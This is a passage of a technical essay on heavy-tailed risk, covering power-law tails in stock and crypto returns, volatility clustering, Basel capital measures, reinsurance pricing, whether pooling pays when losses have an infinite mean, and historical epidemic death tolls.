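*Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) reports that estimates of the tail parameter from other markets and sampling frequencies have consistently been around 3. Xavier Gabaix and co-authors called this the cubic law. One proposed explanation is that the sizes of institutional investors follow a power law, so their orders do too, and the largest orders move prices the most.

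### What an α near 3 implies

If α is 3, the mean and variance of returns are finite but the fourth moment is infinite. Kurtosis depends on the fourth moment, so the sample kurtosis keeps growing with the sample size n, roughly as n^(1/3). Ten times as much data roughly doubles it. A kurtosis of 20 from ten years of returns and one of 40 from a hundred years could therefore come from the same distribution.

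The value of α also changes how often a forecaster should expect a crash. Suppose an index loses more than 5 percent in a day about once every four years. Under a power tail with α = 3, a loss of more than 20 percent is 64 times rarer, so it would happen about once every 256 years. With α = 1.7, it would happen about once every 42 years.

### Recent evidence on stocks and cryptocurrencies

Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, studied one-minute prices of US stocks from 2003 to 2025, Brazilian stocks from 2020 to 2025 and cryptocurrencies from 2017 to 2025. A power law generally fitted the extreme returns better than a q-Gaussian, but the researchers prefer the q-Gaussian because it also describes ordinary returns. For q between 1 and 3, the q-Gaussian is a rescaled Student t with (3 − q)/(q − 1) degrees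 of freedom, so it also has a fat tail, with α = 3 when q = 1.5.

The evidence for a power law is weaker for Bitcoin. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) tests Bitcoin's daily returns with the Clauset procedure and rejects a power law for both 2016–2020 and 2021–2026. It can't reject one for 2010–2015, but attributes this to having only 234 tail observations. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) finds power-law tails for the S&P 500 and its member companies but not for Bitcoin. A stretched exponential fits the tail of Bitcoin's volatility, apart from some outliers.

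As with networks, rejecting an exact power law does not rule out regular variation. But if the stretched exponential is right, a forecast that extrapolates with α = 3 will overstate the risk of sufficiently large losses. A forecaster should calculate extreme Bitcoin losses under both models.

### Volatility clustering and the extremal index

The estimates of α describe how large extreme returns are, but not when they occur. Volatility, the typical size of returns, stays high for weeks or months after a shock, so large losses tend to come in groups. Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that S&P returns are essentially uncorrelated beyond 20 minutes, whereas their absolute sizes remain correlated for months. According to *The statistical properties of the volatility of price fluctuations*, this correlation decays as a power of the time between the returns.

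Clustering also affects returns over longer periods. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues shuffled the one-minute returns and added them up, the sums quickly approached a normal distribution. In the original order, the power law persisted for returns over up to about four days. Dependence between companies has a similar effect. When Plerou and colleagues shuffled each of 500 companies' returns separately, so that their crashes no longer coincided, the returns of the resulting index also approached a normal distribution quickly.

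The extremal index θ measures how strongly extremes cluster. When losses are dependent, the earlier formula for the largest of n losses becomes

P(max ≤ x) ≈ exp(−nθS(x)),

where θ is between 0 and 1. Independent losses have θ = 1, and a cluster of exceedances contains 1/θ of them on average.

For example, suppose each day's loss is the larger of two independent shocks, that day's and the previous day's. One large shock then causes large losses on two days in a row, and S(x) is about twice the chance that a single shock exceeds x. But the largest of n losses is the largest of n + 1 shocks, so nS(x) is about twice the expected number of shocks above x, and θ is 1/2.

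A forecaster can estimate θ by choosing a threshold and a gap, such as ten days, and starting a new cluster whenever at least that many days have passed without an exceedance. The estimate is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, so 60 exceedances in 24 clusters give an estimate of 0.4.

An average of 2.5 losses exceed the 1-in-100 level in a year of 250 trading days. The chance of a year with none is 8 percent if losses are independent and 37 percent if θ is 0.4, because clustering concentrates the exceedances in fewer, worse years. Clustering doesn't bias the long-run α, but 60 exceedances in 24 clusters contain less information than 60 independent ones. Chen and Wang warn that the Hill method can be sensitive to this kind of dependence.

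### The two-stage method

A risk manager needs a forecast for tomorrow, which should be higher after a turbulent week than after a calm one. Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey published the standard method in 2000. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model of changing volatility to the returns. The usual choice is GARCH, in which tomorrow's variance is c + ar² + bv², where r is today's return, v is today's volatility, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data.
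2. Divide each day's return, after subtracting its expected value, by the volatility that the model gave for that day. If the model is good, these residuals no longer cluster.
3. Reverse the signs of the residuals and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances of a high threshold.
4. Calculate the extreme quantile and expected shortfall of the residuals, and multiply both by the volatility forecast for tomorrow. Subtract tomorrow's expected return if it is large enough to matter.

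Suppose returns are measured in percent and a = 0.08, b = 0.9 and c = 0.02, so that long-run volatility is 1 percent a day. The residuals exceed a threshold of 1.25 one time in ten, and the fitted tail has σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2. The formulas given earlier yield a 1-in-100 residual of 2.71 and an expected shortfall of 3.70. When volatility is at its long-run level, the forecaster reports a 1-in-100 loss of 2.7 percent. If the index then falls 5 percent, the variance rises to 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.92, and volatility to 1.71 percent. The next day's 1-in-100 loss is 4.6 percent, and the expected shortfall is 6.3 percent.

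In McNeil and Frey's backtests on daily returns, this method gave better one-day forecasts than methods that left out either changing volatility or the heavy tail of the residuals.

Changing volatility can produce a fat tail even if the residuals are normal. In the simplest version of the model, ARCH, b is zero, and α is the positive number that solves a^(α/2)E|Z|^α = 1, where Z is standard normal. When a = 0.73, α is 3. Residuals should therefore usually have a thinner tail than returns. If a study finds the opposite, its threshold may be too low.

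This problem affects *Revisiting Equity—Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* (Afroz, Shirvani and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a GARCH model to the Dow Jones index and three portfolios of exchange-traded funds, then applied the Hill estimator to the 100 largest negative residuals. The estimate of α was 2.34 for the Dow and between 2.56 and 2.63 for the portfolios. But the portfolios' test period covers only about 750 days, so if about half the residuals were negative, the largest 100 make up more than a quarter of the negative ones. At that threshold, the Hill estimator would give about 2.9 even for normal residuals, a value inside all three portfolios' 95 percent intervals. If the estimator used only the largest 7 percent of the negative residuals, it would give about 5.4 for normal residuals, so an estimate near 2.6 at that threshold would be much stronger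 evidence of a fat tail.

### Whether α changes over time

The two-stage method lets volatility change every day but keeps the residuals' α fixed. Mandelbrot found some support for a constant α in cotton returns, where the log-log plots for 1900–1905 and 1944–1958 had the same shape and differed only in scale. He conjectured that only the scale had changed since 1816, except possibly during the Civil War and periods of price control. The estimates near 3 for US stocks come from overlapping periods between 1962 and 1996, so they provide little evidence about whether α changes over time.

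Shorter changes are hard to detect. With 50 independent exceedances in each of two periods, a test at the 5 percent level would miss a fall in α from 3 to 2 about half the time. Bryan Kelly and Hao Jiang dealt with the shortage of data by pooling the daily returns of all US stocks within each month. Their monthly estimates, published in 2014, show persistent rises and falls in tail risk. But a Hill estimate can also move when the mix of calm and volatile stocks changes, so their results are not conclusive evidence that α itself changes. A cautious forecaster can keep α fixed over time but give it a range wide enough to include the estimates from different periods.

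### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Banks must hold capital against losses on the assets they trade. For many years, the international rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision based this capital on the 99 percent value-at-risk, the loss a bank has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. The committee's 2016 standard replaced it with the 97.5 percent expected shortfall, the mean of the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. Value-at-risk doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are, so two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk but very different worst cases.

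For a normal distribution with mean zero, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For a power tail, the 97.5 percent value-at-risk is the 99 percent one divided by 2.5^(1/α), and the expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times that. Therefore

97.5% expected shortfall / 99% value-at-risk = [α/(α − 1)]/2.5^(1/α).

| Tail | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.005 |
| α = 4 | 1.06 |
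| α = 3 | 1.11 |
| α = 2 | 1.26 |
| α = 1.5 | 1.63 |
| α = 1.2 | 2.80 |

For a typical stock portfolio with α near 3, changing the measure raises the figure by about 11 percent. The increase is larger for positions with fatter tails, but only if the bank's model includes those tails. A bank that assumes normal returns would report nearly the same figure under either measure.

Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than value-at-risk. With 250 independent daily losses and α = 3, the relative standard error is roughly 27 percent for the 97.5 percent expected shortfall and 21 percent for the 99 percent value-at-risk.

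The committee still uses value-at-risk for backtesting. A bank with five or more exceedances of its 99 percent value-at-risk in 250 days faces a higher capital requirement. If its forecasts are correct and the exceedances are independent, the bank has about an 11 percent chance of reaching five. The chance rises to about 20 percent if the bank uses the correct long-run value-at-risk but ignores current volatility, and its exceedances have θ = 0.4 and geometrically distributed cluster sizes. The two-stage method avoids this increase because exceedances of a correct daily forecast don't cluster.

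### Banks' operational losses

Operational losses, such as those from rogue trading, fraud and legal settlements, come from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. Under the Basel rules of 2004, banks could use their own models to calculate the capital required for such losses if their regulators approved. The required amount was the 99.9 percent quantile of a year's total losses, a level that losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand on average.

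In the same year, Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analyzed losses that the Basel Committee had collected from banks. Chen and Wang report that his estimates of α for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, two of them significantly at the 95 percent level. Later studies they cite found an α of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.65 for the sizes of detected frauds in firms.

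A quantile is finite even when the mean is not, so the capital rule still gives a finite amount at these values of α. Suppose a bank averages ten losses above €1 million a year, and these follow an exact Pareto distribution. A yearly total far out in the tail nearly always comes from one huge loss. The 99.9 percent quantile of the yearly total is therefore close to the level that a single loss exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000, which is €1 million × 10,000^(1/α).

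| α | Approximate capital |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | €2.2 billion |
| 1 | €10 billion |
| 0.9 | €28 billion |
| 0.7 | €518 billion |

The capital for the same ten losses a year varies by a factor of 240 across the range of Moscadelli's estimates. No bank could hold €518 billion against such losses, and few could justify holding €28 billion rather than €10 billion because of a 0.1 difference in α, which is about the standard error of α with 100 exceedances.

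In 2006, Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin examined what happens when losses have an infinite mean. One loss can account for most of a bank's total, and combining business lines may not reduce risk as it usually does. They also cautioned against accepting an infinite-mean model without checking how the data arose, since mixing different kinds of losses can distort the estimated tail. For example, if a sample combines a few legal settlements with thousands of processing errors, the estimated α may not describe either kind of loss. Pooling banks of very different sizes can also make the tail look fatter than it is for any one bank.

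The Basel Committee decided in 2017 to withdraw the internal models. It considered them too complex, and their results varied too much between banks to be comparable. The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its past losses. Let R be 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years, divided by the part of the requirement that depends on income. The formula multiplies the income-based part by

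log(e − 1 + R^0.8).

This multiplier is 1 when R = 1, 2.1 when R = 10 and 3.7 when R = 100. National regulators may set it to 1 for every bank, which removes the effect of past losses. The ten-year average is a sample mean, so one huge loss can dominate it, but the logarithm limits the effect on capital. The formula is much more stable than the earlier models, but it doesn't estimate the chance of a ruinous loss.

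### How people forecast fat-tailed growth

Financial analysts often forecast without an explicit tail model, and their errors suggest that they underestimate how unusual extreme values are. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025) studied about 122,000 observations of companies' sales growth and analysts' forecasts from 2000 to 2023. After adjusting for each company's average growth and volatility, they found a tail with α of about 2.7.

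They compared each forecast revision with the error that remained afterwards. If analysts use information well, the revision should not predict the error. For the middle 80 percent of revisions, sales tended to move further in the direction of the revision than analysts expected, so the analysts had underreacted. For the most extreme 10 percent at either end, they had overreacted. The pattern didn't vary with the analysts' experience. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, had earlier found the same reversal in a smaller sample, both inside and outside the United States.

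Their explanation is that growth has a persistent part, which is normal, and a temporary part, which has a fat tail. If h is the density of growth g, measured from its average, the best forecast of next year's growth is

−ρs² × (d/dg) log h(g),

where s² is the variance of the persistent part and ρ measures how much of it carries over to the next year. In the middle of the distribution, h is close to normal and the forecast rises in proportion to g. In the upper tail, h is close to a multiple of g^(-α-1), so the forecast becomes ρs²(α + 1)/g, which falls as g rises. Moderately high growth is a good sign for next year, while extraordinary growth is usually a one-off. A forecaster who assumes that both parts are normal applies the same rule throughout and therefore overreacts to extremes. If the rule is right on average, it must also underreact to ordinary news.

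An online experiment supports this account. The researchers recruited 403 people to forecast artificial series. When the series had a fat tail, participants underreacted to revisions in the middle fifth and overreacted to the rest. When the series was normally distributed, they overreacted throughout, with no significant difference between the middle and the ends.

In the estimated model, ignoring the fat tail entirely raises the mean squared error, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, by only about 1.2 percent, and the partial mistake that analysts appear to make raises it by only 0.1 percent. With fewer than about 100 observations to learn from, the simple rule forecasts better than the more complicated one. But unpredictable temporary shocks make up most of the squared error, so this measure is not very sensitive to how well someone handles extremes. The study also concerns forecasts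 of average growth, so it doesn't show how accurately analysts judge the probability of an extreme year.

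## Insurance: pricing and pooling large losses

An insurer sets its prices before it knows its losses. It can limit its exposure by capping what it pays on each loss or by sharing losses with other insurers. A cap makes the expected cost finite for any α. Sharing helps when the mean loss is finite, but can leave every member of the pool worse off when the mean is infinite.

### The expected cost of a layer

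Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, against their largest losses. In an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of each loss that falls between two levels, a and b. This band is called a layer. For a layer from 10 to 20 million, the reinsurer pays nothing on a loss of 8 million, 5 million on a loss of 15 million, and 10 million on any loss of 20 million or more.

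The earlier formula for the mean integrates S(x) over every level x. For a layer, only the levels between a and b count, so

expected payment per loss = ∫ S(x) dx, with x running from a to b.

For a Pareto loss that starts at 1 million, S(x) is x^(-α) when amounts are in millions. The integral is (b^(1-α) − a^(1-α))/(1 − α), or log(b/a) when α is 1.

| α | Layer from 10 to 20 million | Layer from 100 to 200 million | Everything above 10 million |
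|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.19 million | 0.06 million | 0.63 million |
| 1 | 0.69 million | 0.69 million | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1.54 million | 3.07 million | infinite |

The reinsurer multiplies these figures by the expected number of losses a year and adds a margin for expenses and capital.

For a Pareto loss with tail parameter α, raising both ends of an insurance layer tenfold multiplies its expected cost by 10^(1-α). At α = 1, every layer whose top is twice its bottom has the same expected cost, and at α = 0.7 the layer from 100 to 200 million has about twice the expected cost of the layer from 10 to 20 million. Any single layer has a finite expected cost because the payment can't exceed the layer's width. But when α is at or below 1, the expected costs of successive layers add up to infinity, so no premium can cover the expected cost of an uncapped contract.

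The expected cost of a capped layer stays finite and changes gradually as α reaches 1. As α falls from 1.13 to 1, the expected cost of the lower layer rises from 0.49 to 0.69 million, while the expected cost of everything above 10 million rises from 5.7 million to infinity.

A finite price can still be very uncertain. The higher layer costs about 50 times as much at α = 0.7 as at α = 1.5. Claims records help most with the lower layer, because they show how often losses exceed 10 million. Per loss above 10 million, the lower layer costs 5.9 million at α = 1.5 and 7.7 million at α = 0.7, but the higher layer's cost still ranges from 1.9 to 15.4 million. If a reinsurer considers the table's three values of α equally likely, its expected cost for the higher layer is 1.27 million per original loss, nearly twice the figure for α = 1.

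Basing the premium on average past payments avoids choosing α, but the actuary must still decide how much weight to give the worst year. According to Cooke and Nieboer, actuaries at the US National Flood Insurance Program gave 2005, the year of hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma, a weight of 1 percent in their historical average so that it would not overwhelm the earlier years. Equal weighting over a record of about 30 years would have given it more than 3 percent. A low weight keeps premiums stable, but it is justified only if such years are correspondingly rare, and an average of past losses can't show whether they are.

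### How fat the tails of insured losses are

Published estimates of α differ widely between types of loss, and so does the evidence behind them.

| Losses | Basis | α |
|---|---|---|
| Danish fire insurance | 2,167 losses, 1980–1990 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | 10,915 costs, 1983–1995 | 0.85, rising to about 1.2 at high thresholds |
| French marine insurance | 1,274 losses, 2003–2006 | 0.9, rising to about 1.2 at high thresholds |
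| Wind catastrophes | 40 losses, in a 1984 textbook | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Nuclear accidents | 216 incidents and accidents | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Cyber incidents | studies from 2019 and 2020 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Earthquakes | seismic theory, 2009 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Major damage insurance in Switzerland | regulator's default values, 2021 | 1 to 2 |

Several of these figures come from *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023), which describes the replacement for the mean-excess plot mentioned earlier. Klar takes every pair of losses above a threshold, divides their difference by their sum, and averages the results. For a Pareto tail, this average is the same at every threshold and depends only on α. It is 0.39 at α = 1 and higher for fatter tails. Because each ratio lies between 0 and 1, the method works even when the mean is infinite.

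The Danish fire losses give the firmest result. In 1997, Alexander McNeil estimated α to be between 1.4 and 2.0, and Sidney Resnick settled on 1.4. Klar's estimates are 1.40, 1.70 and 1.82 at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 million kroner. All of these estimates imply a finite mean, and nearly all imply an infinite variance. But the mean loss above a high threshold varies with the estimate, from 3.5 times the threshold at α = 1.4 to 2.2 times at α = 1.82.

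The Alberta estimate is much less secure than its sample size suggests. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) reports a 95 percent interval of 0.776 to 0.918 for the Hill estimate mentioned earlier, which is about 0.85 for the largest 5 percent of the costs. Klar also gets 0.85 at that threshold, about 25,000 Canadian dollars, but 0.94 at 60,000 and 1.17 at 150,000, where 142 observations remain. Klar concludes that the data favor a finite mean with an infinite variance. This is more plausible than an infinite mean, but even if the estimate of 1.17 were as precise as a Hill estimate, its interval would run from 0.98 to 1.36, which just includes values that imply an infinite mean.

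The French marine losses show a similar rise, but with far fewer observations. The Hill estimate is 0.916, with an interval of 0.674 to 1.158, so we can't tell from these data whether the mean is finite.

The wind losses are weak evidence for a figure often repeated in the literature. Goodness-of-fit tests do not reject a Pareto distribution for the 40 losses, and estimates of α that assume this distribution range from 0.605 to 0.791. Klar's estimate, however, rises from 0.79 for the full sample to 1.26 for the largest 15 losses and 2.89 for the largest 10. Ten losses are too few to determine α, but the estimates show little sign of a stable Pareto tail.

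Marius Hofert and Mario Wüthrich reported an α of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents in 2012. Klar examined the 125 costs above $10 million in a later data set. He estimated α at 0.49 from the largest 64, 0.76 from the largest 31 and 0.57 from the largest 13. These estimates are unstable, but all are below 1, and Klar considers an infinite mean very likely. The evidence for an infinite mean is stronger here than for the Alberta fires, even though the sample is much smaller.

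The cyber estimates, by Martin Eling and co-authors, fall in the same range. An insurer should be more careful about extrapolating from them, because the attacks and the systems they target change quickly. One piece of malware can also hit thousands of policyholders at once, and the α for individual losses does not describe that risk.

The earthquake range comes from seismic theory, which Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden used in 2009. Such theory points to a fat tail because each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer but multiplies the energy released by about 32. Energy therefore has an α of log 10/log 32, or about 0.67. Damage also depends on where the earthquake strikes and how people have built there, so α for losses can be quite different.

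The Swiss values are defaults that the financial regulator, FINMA, provides for its solvency test, including an α of 1 for some aircraft insurance. They show what a regulator considers reasonable but are not independent evidence about the tail. Chen and Wang also list studies with an α of about 1 for some Belgian fire losses and well below 1 for large commercial property losses at two Lloyd's syndicates, so a default between 1 and 2 won't suit every portfolio.

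### Why pooling works when the mean is finite

Suppose n insurers each face one loss a year, and the losses are independent and have the same distribution. If the insurers share the total equally, each pays the average of the n losses.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) gives a short argument for why pooling helps. If each of n insurers instead paid one of the n losses in full, chosen at random, it would face the same risk as keeping its own loss, because all the losses have the same distribution. For any given set of losses, the insurer's average payment in this lottery equals its share in the pool. Pooling therefore removes the lottery without changing the expected payment, which any risk-averse insurer prefers. When the mean is infinite, the expected payment is infinite either way, and the argument no longer gives a reason to pool.

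The tail shows what happens instead. The average exceeds a high level x when the total exceeds nx. For a fat tail, this nearly always happens because a single loss exceeds nx. Each of the n losses does so with probability close to n^(-α)S(x), so

P(average > x) ≈ n^(1-α) S(x).

When ten insurers pool their losses, each insurer's chance of an extreme payment is multiplied by 0.32 at α = 1.5, by 1 at α = 1 and by 2 at α = 0.7. Each insurer pays a tenth of any loss but is exposed to ten times as many losses. When α is below 1, the extra exposure outweighs the smaller share.

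### The reversal at every level

That approximation applies only to very high levels. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with the same α ≤ 1. For every level x above the minimum loss, an insurer's payout is more likely to exceed x if it takes shares of several such losses, with the shares adding up to 1, than if it keeps one whole loss.

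The case of two losses with α = 1 and equal shares needs only a little algebra. Let the minimum be 1, so that S(x) = 1/x. The average exceeds x whenever either loss exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The probability that at least one of them does is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This is greater than 1/x, because x(4x − 3) is greater than (2x − 1)² by x − 1. The average can also exceed x when neither loss is above 2x − 1, and integrating over all the possibilities gives the exact probability:

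P(average > x) = 1/x + log(2x − 1)/(2x²).

Pooling raises the probability from 10 percent to 11.5 percent at x = 10, but only from 1 percent to 1.03 percent at x = 100. As x grows, the ratio of the pooled probability to the unpooled one approaches n^(1-α), which is 1 here.

The result for α below 1 follows from the case α = 1. A Pareto loss with α below 1 is a Pareto loss with α = 1 raised to the power 1/α. Because 1/α is greater than 1, the average of two transformed losses is at least as large as the transformed average, so pooling is at least as harmful as it is at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the exact probability that the average of two losses exceeds x is √(2x − 1)/x. At x = 100 this is 14.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single loss.

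If losses have a finite mean, pooling them cannot raise the chance of exceeding every level. The mean is the area under the survival function, so raising that chance at every level would also raise the mean. But an average of losses has the same mean as a single loss.

The theorem means that an insurer that sets its capital at an extreme quantile needs more capital if it joins a pool than if it keeps its own loss, whichever probability the regulator chooses. Chen and colleagues show that the result also covers catastrophe losses, where each loss is zero unless a rare event triggers it.

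In their later paper on risk exchange, Chen and colleagues let insurers with such losses trade with each other. In equilibrium, the insurers may swap whole losses but never split them. Insurers can still gain by passing losses to outside investors who have no initial losses and tolerate more risk. This suggests that new capital from outside the industry may help when sharing among existing insurers does not.

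### How far the reversal extends

The original theorem compares a pool with a single loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, compare pools with each other and find that dividing the losses more evenly always increases the risk. For example, an equal pool of three losses is riskier than an equal pool of two. The result still holds when each insurer covers only the part of a loss above a deductible, so pooling also increases the risk of uncapped excess-of-loss cover.

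They also found that an infinite mean alone does not guarantee that pooling raises the probability of a large loss. The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and its mean is infinite. If these payments are losses, a single loss is at least 8 with probability 25 percent, but the average of three independent losses is at least 8 with probability 23.8 percent.

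Two papers from 2026 cover more kinds of losses. Vincent allows the losses to have different distributions and compares the pool with a single loss chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. Under the conditions of this "one-basket theorem", the pool is at least as likely as the single loss to exceed any given level. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison between pools to all distributions for which S(1/x) is a concave function of x. These include the Fréchet distribution with α at or below 1 and many Burr distributions with infinite means. If an insurer's yearly total is the sum of a Poisson number of independent claims, more even sharing is always worse if and only if the individual claims belong to this class.

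Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that build up over time. They give conditions under which pooling raises risk over every period, and show that pooling can then increase the chance that an insurer runs out of money before a given date. They also give an example in which pooling raises the risk at every level over long periods but not over a short one. Their more important result for forecasters is that two losses can have the same tail in the limit, yet pooling raises the risk at every level for only one of them. An estimate of α below 1 therefore implies only that pooling raises the risk far enough out in the tail, and doesn't determine whether it does so at the levels where an insurer holds its capital.

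The effect of pooling also depends on how losses are related. If all losses are always equal, pooling makes no difference. Chen and Wang cite work showing that, for some kinds of positive dependence, stronger dependence makes extreme totals less likely when the mean is infinite and more likely when it is finite. An insurer that assumes stronger dependence in an infinite-mean model as a safety margin may therefore lower its estimate of the risk.

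### Bounded losses, policy caps and limited liability

One objection is that real losses are bounded, because a fire can't destroy more property than exists and the amount of money in the world is finite. Every real loss therefore has a finite mean, so pooling can't raise the risk at every level.

Chen and Wang accept that losses are bounded, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a bound can give results that vary with the bound. For the Pareto loss with α = 0.7, a maximum of 1 billion gives a mean of 24 million, while a maximum of 1 trillion gives 208 million. If nobody knows the maximum to within a factor of a thousand, knowing that the mean is finite doesn't help much with pricing uncapped cover. For the layer from 10 to 20 million, the maximum makes no difference at all, as long as it is above 20 million. The unbounded model is a reasonable description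 there if it fits losses of that size. (Another way to handle a known maximum, transforming the data before fitting, appears in the discussion of pandemic deaths.)

Bounds on losses matter more for pooling. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues shows that when policies cap each loss, pooling still raises an insurer's chance of paying more than a given amount, up to a limit. With equal shares, this limit is the cap divided by the number of insurers. The table shows the chance that an insurer pays more than 100 million or 300 million when α is 0.7, the smallest loss is 1 million, and policies cap each loss at 1 billion.

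| | More than 100 million | More than 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| In a pool of 10 | at least 7.7% | less than 0.5% |
| In a pool of 100 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

In the pool of ten, a single loss at the cap costs every member 100 million, and any of the ten losses could reach the cap. A member pays more than 300 million only if at least three of the ten losses are very large. An insurer with 100 million of capital should therefore stay out of the pool of ten, but one with 300 million should join it. Both should join the pool of 100.

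Insurers with little capital have no reason to join a pool until it is already large, so a useful pool may never form. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden called this a non-diversification trap and used it to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the industry as a whole could afford to.

Limited liability means that an insurer's owners can lose no more than its capital. It has a different effect from a policy cap because it limits the insurer's share of the pooled losses, whereas a policy cap limits each loss before pooling. If pooling makes the insurer's payment more likely to exceed any given level, it still raises the owners' expected loss under limited liability. With two Pareto losses, α = 1 and capital of 100 million, the owners' expected loss is 5.6 million if the insurer keeps its own loss and 6.3 million if it pools. Limited liability makes this expected loss finite,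 but policyholders or the government have to bear whatever the insurer can't pay.

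## Pandemic deaths: how fat the tail is

Historical epidemics are few, their death tolls are often guesses, and nobody knows how many are missing from the records. Most estimates of α for epidemics are below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the best-known set of records about equally well.

### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics with over 1,000 deaths, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Where their sources gave a range for the toll, they used the midpoint. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39 percent of the deaths on the list. Together with the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, it accounts for 74 percent.

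Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.62, so α is about 0.62. They first transformed the tolls to allow for the limit set by the world's population, but this changes even the largest toll by less than 1 percent. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 2.64 for ξ, or 0.38 to 1.67 for α. The interval excludes a finite variance but not a finite mean. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data from the upper tail could yield a finite mean, but they prefer to treat it as infinite, citing the maximum-to-sum plot and the Hill estimates, which are weak evidence in a sample this small.

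They also tested how much the estimate depends on the quality of the records. They made 10,000 copies of the data and changed each death toll at random by up to 20 percent. The estimate of ξ was above 1 in every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In another 10,000 copies, they left out between one and seven epidemics, and the estimate was again consistently above 1.

The first check shows that moderate errors in the tolls have little effect on the tail parameter ξ, which depends on the ratios between tolls. The largest toll is almost 700 times the threshold, so an error of 20 percent is comparatively small. Even much larger errors can have little effect. A 2026 version of *List of epidemics and pandemics*, the Wikipedia list that supplied most of the records, puts the Black Death at 25 to 50 million deaths. Using the midpoint, 37.5 million, instead of 137.5 million lowers the Hill estimate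 of ξ above 200,000 deaths by only 2 percent, but it cuts the mean toll of the 72 epidemics from 4.9 to 3.5 million. The 0.10 understates the uncertainty in ξ, because only 25 epidemics determine the estimate and the sampling error is five times as large.

### Epidemics missing from the list

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published an exchange between Taleb and three critics of epidemic forecasting. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner say that the list of 72 epidemics has "astounding selection bias" because it contains only the most noticed outbreaks. They think that thousands of outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people each and that most left no record. The list has no epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS.

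Corral found similar gaps. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, the list contains only the Black Death. After 2000 it contains about one epidemic every two years. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two are in the first half of the list. An 1803 history of Spanish epidemics describes ten that killed more than 10,000 people each and are missing from the list.

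Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value methods focus on the largest events on purpose, which they call "the exact opposite of selection bias". They study epidemics with over 1,000 deaths, and they believe their list includes most or all of these. They also drew nine random subsets of 30 epidemics and fitted a line to the log-log plot of each. The slopes were similar, and they took this as further evidence against selection bias.

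They are right about small outbreaks, because a tail fitted above 200,000 deaths doesn't use smaller tolls. Adding millions of outbreaks with two deaths each would leave ξ unchanged. But the list is clearly far from complete, and missing large epidemics can bias α if the chance of being listed depends on the toll. If that chance grows like x^δ, where x is the toll, the listed tolls have a tail parameter of α − δ. For a true α of 1 to produce an estimate of 0.62, δ has to be 0.38, which makes an epidemic with 10 million deaths 4.4 times as likely to be listed as one with 200,000. A difference that large is easy to believe for the Middle Ages but not for the twentieth century.

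Resampling can't correct this bias, because random subsets of a biased list have the same bias on average. It can only show whether the result depends on a few of the recorded epidemics. A better check is to use a period with more even records. Corral did this with the 50 listed epidemics from 1485 to 2000, a period that excludes the Black Death. A power law fitted to these gave an α of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the full list, so the result doesn't depend on the Black Death. But Corral points out that the shorter list may be incomplete to a similar degree.

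Selection bias from missing epidemics affects estimates of how often outbreaks become disasters even more than it affects α. A quarter of the listed epidemics, 18 in all, killed at least a million people. If there have really been 3,000 outbreaks with over 1,000 deaths, and no unlisted outbreak killed a million, the proportion is 0.6 percent. So even if α is right, a forecaster can't use the list to judge how likely a new outbreak is to become a catastrophe.

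### A lognormal that fits as well

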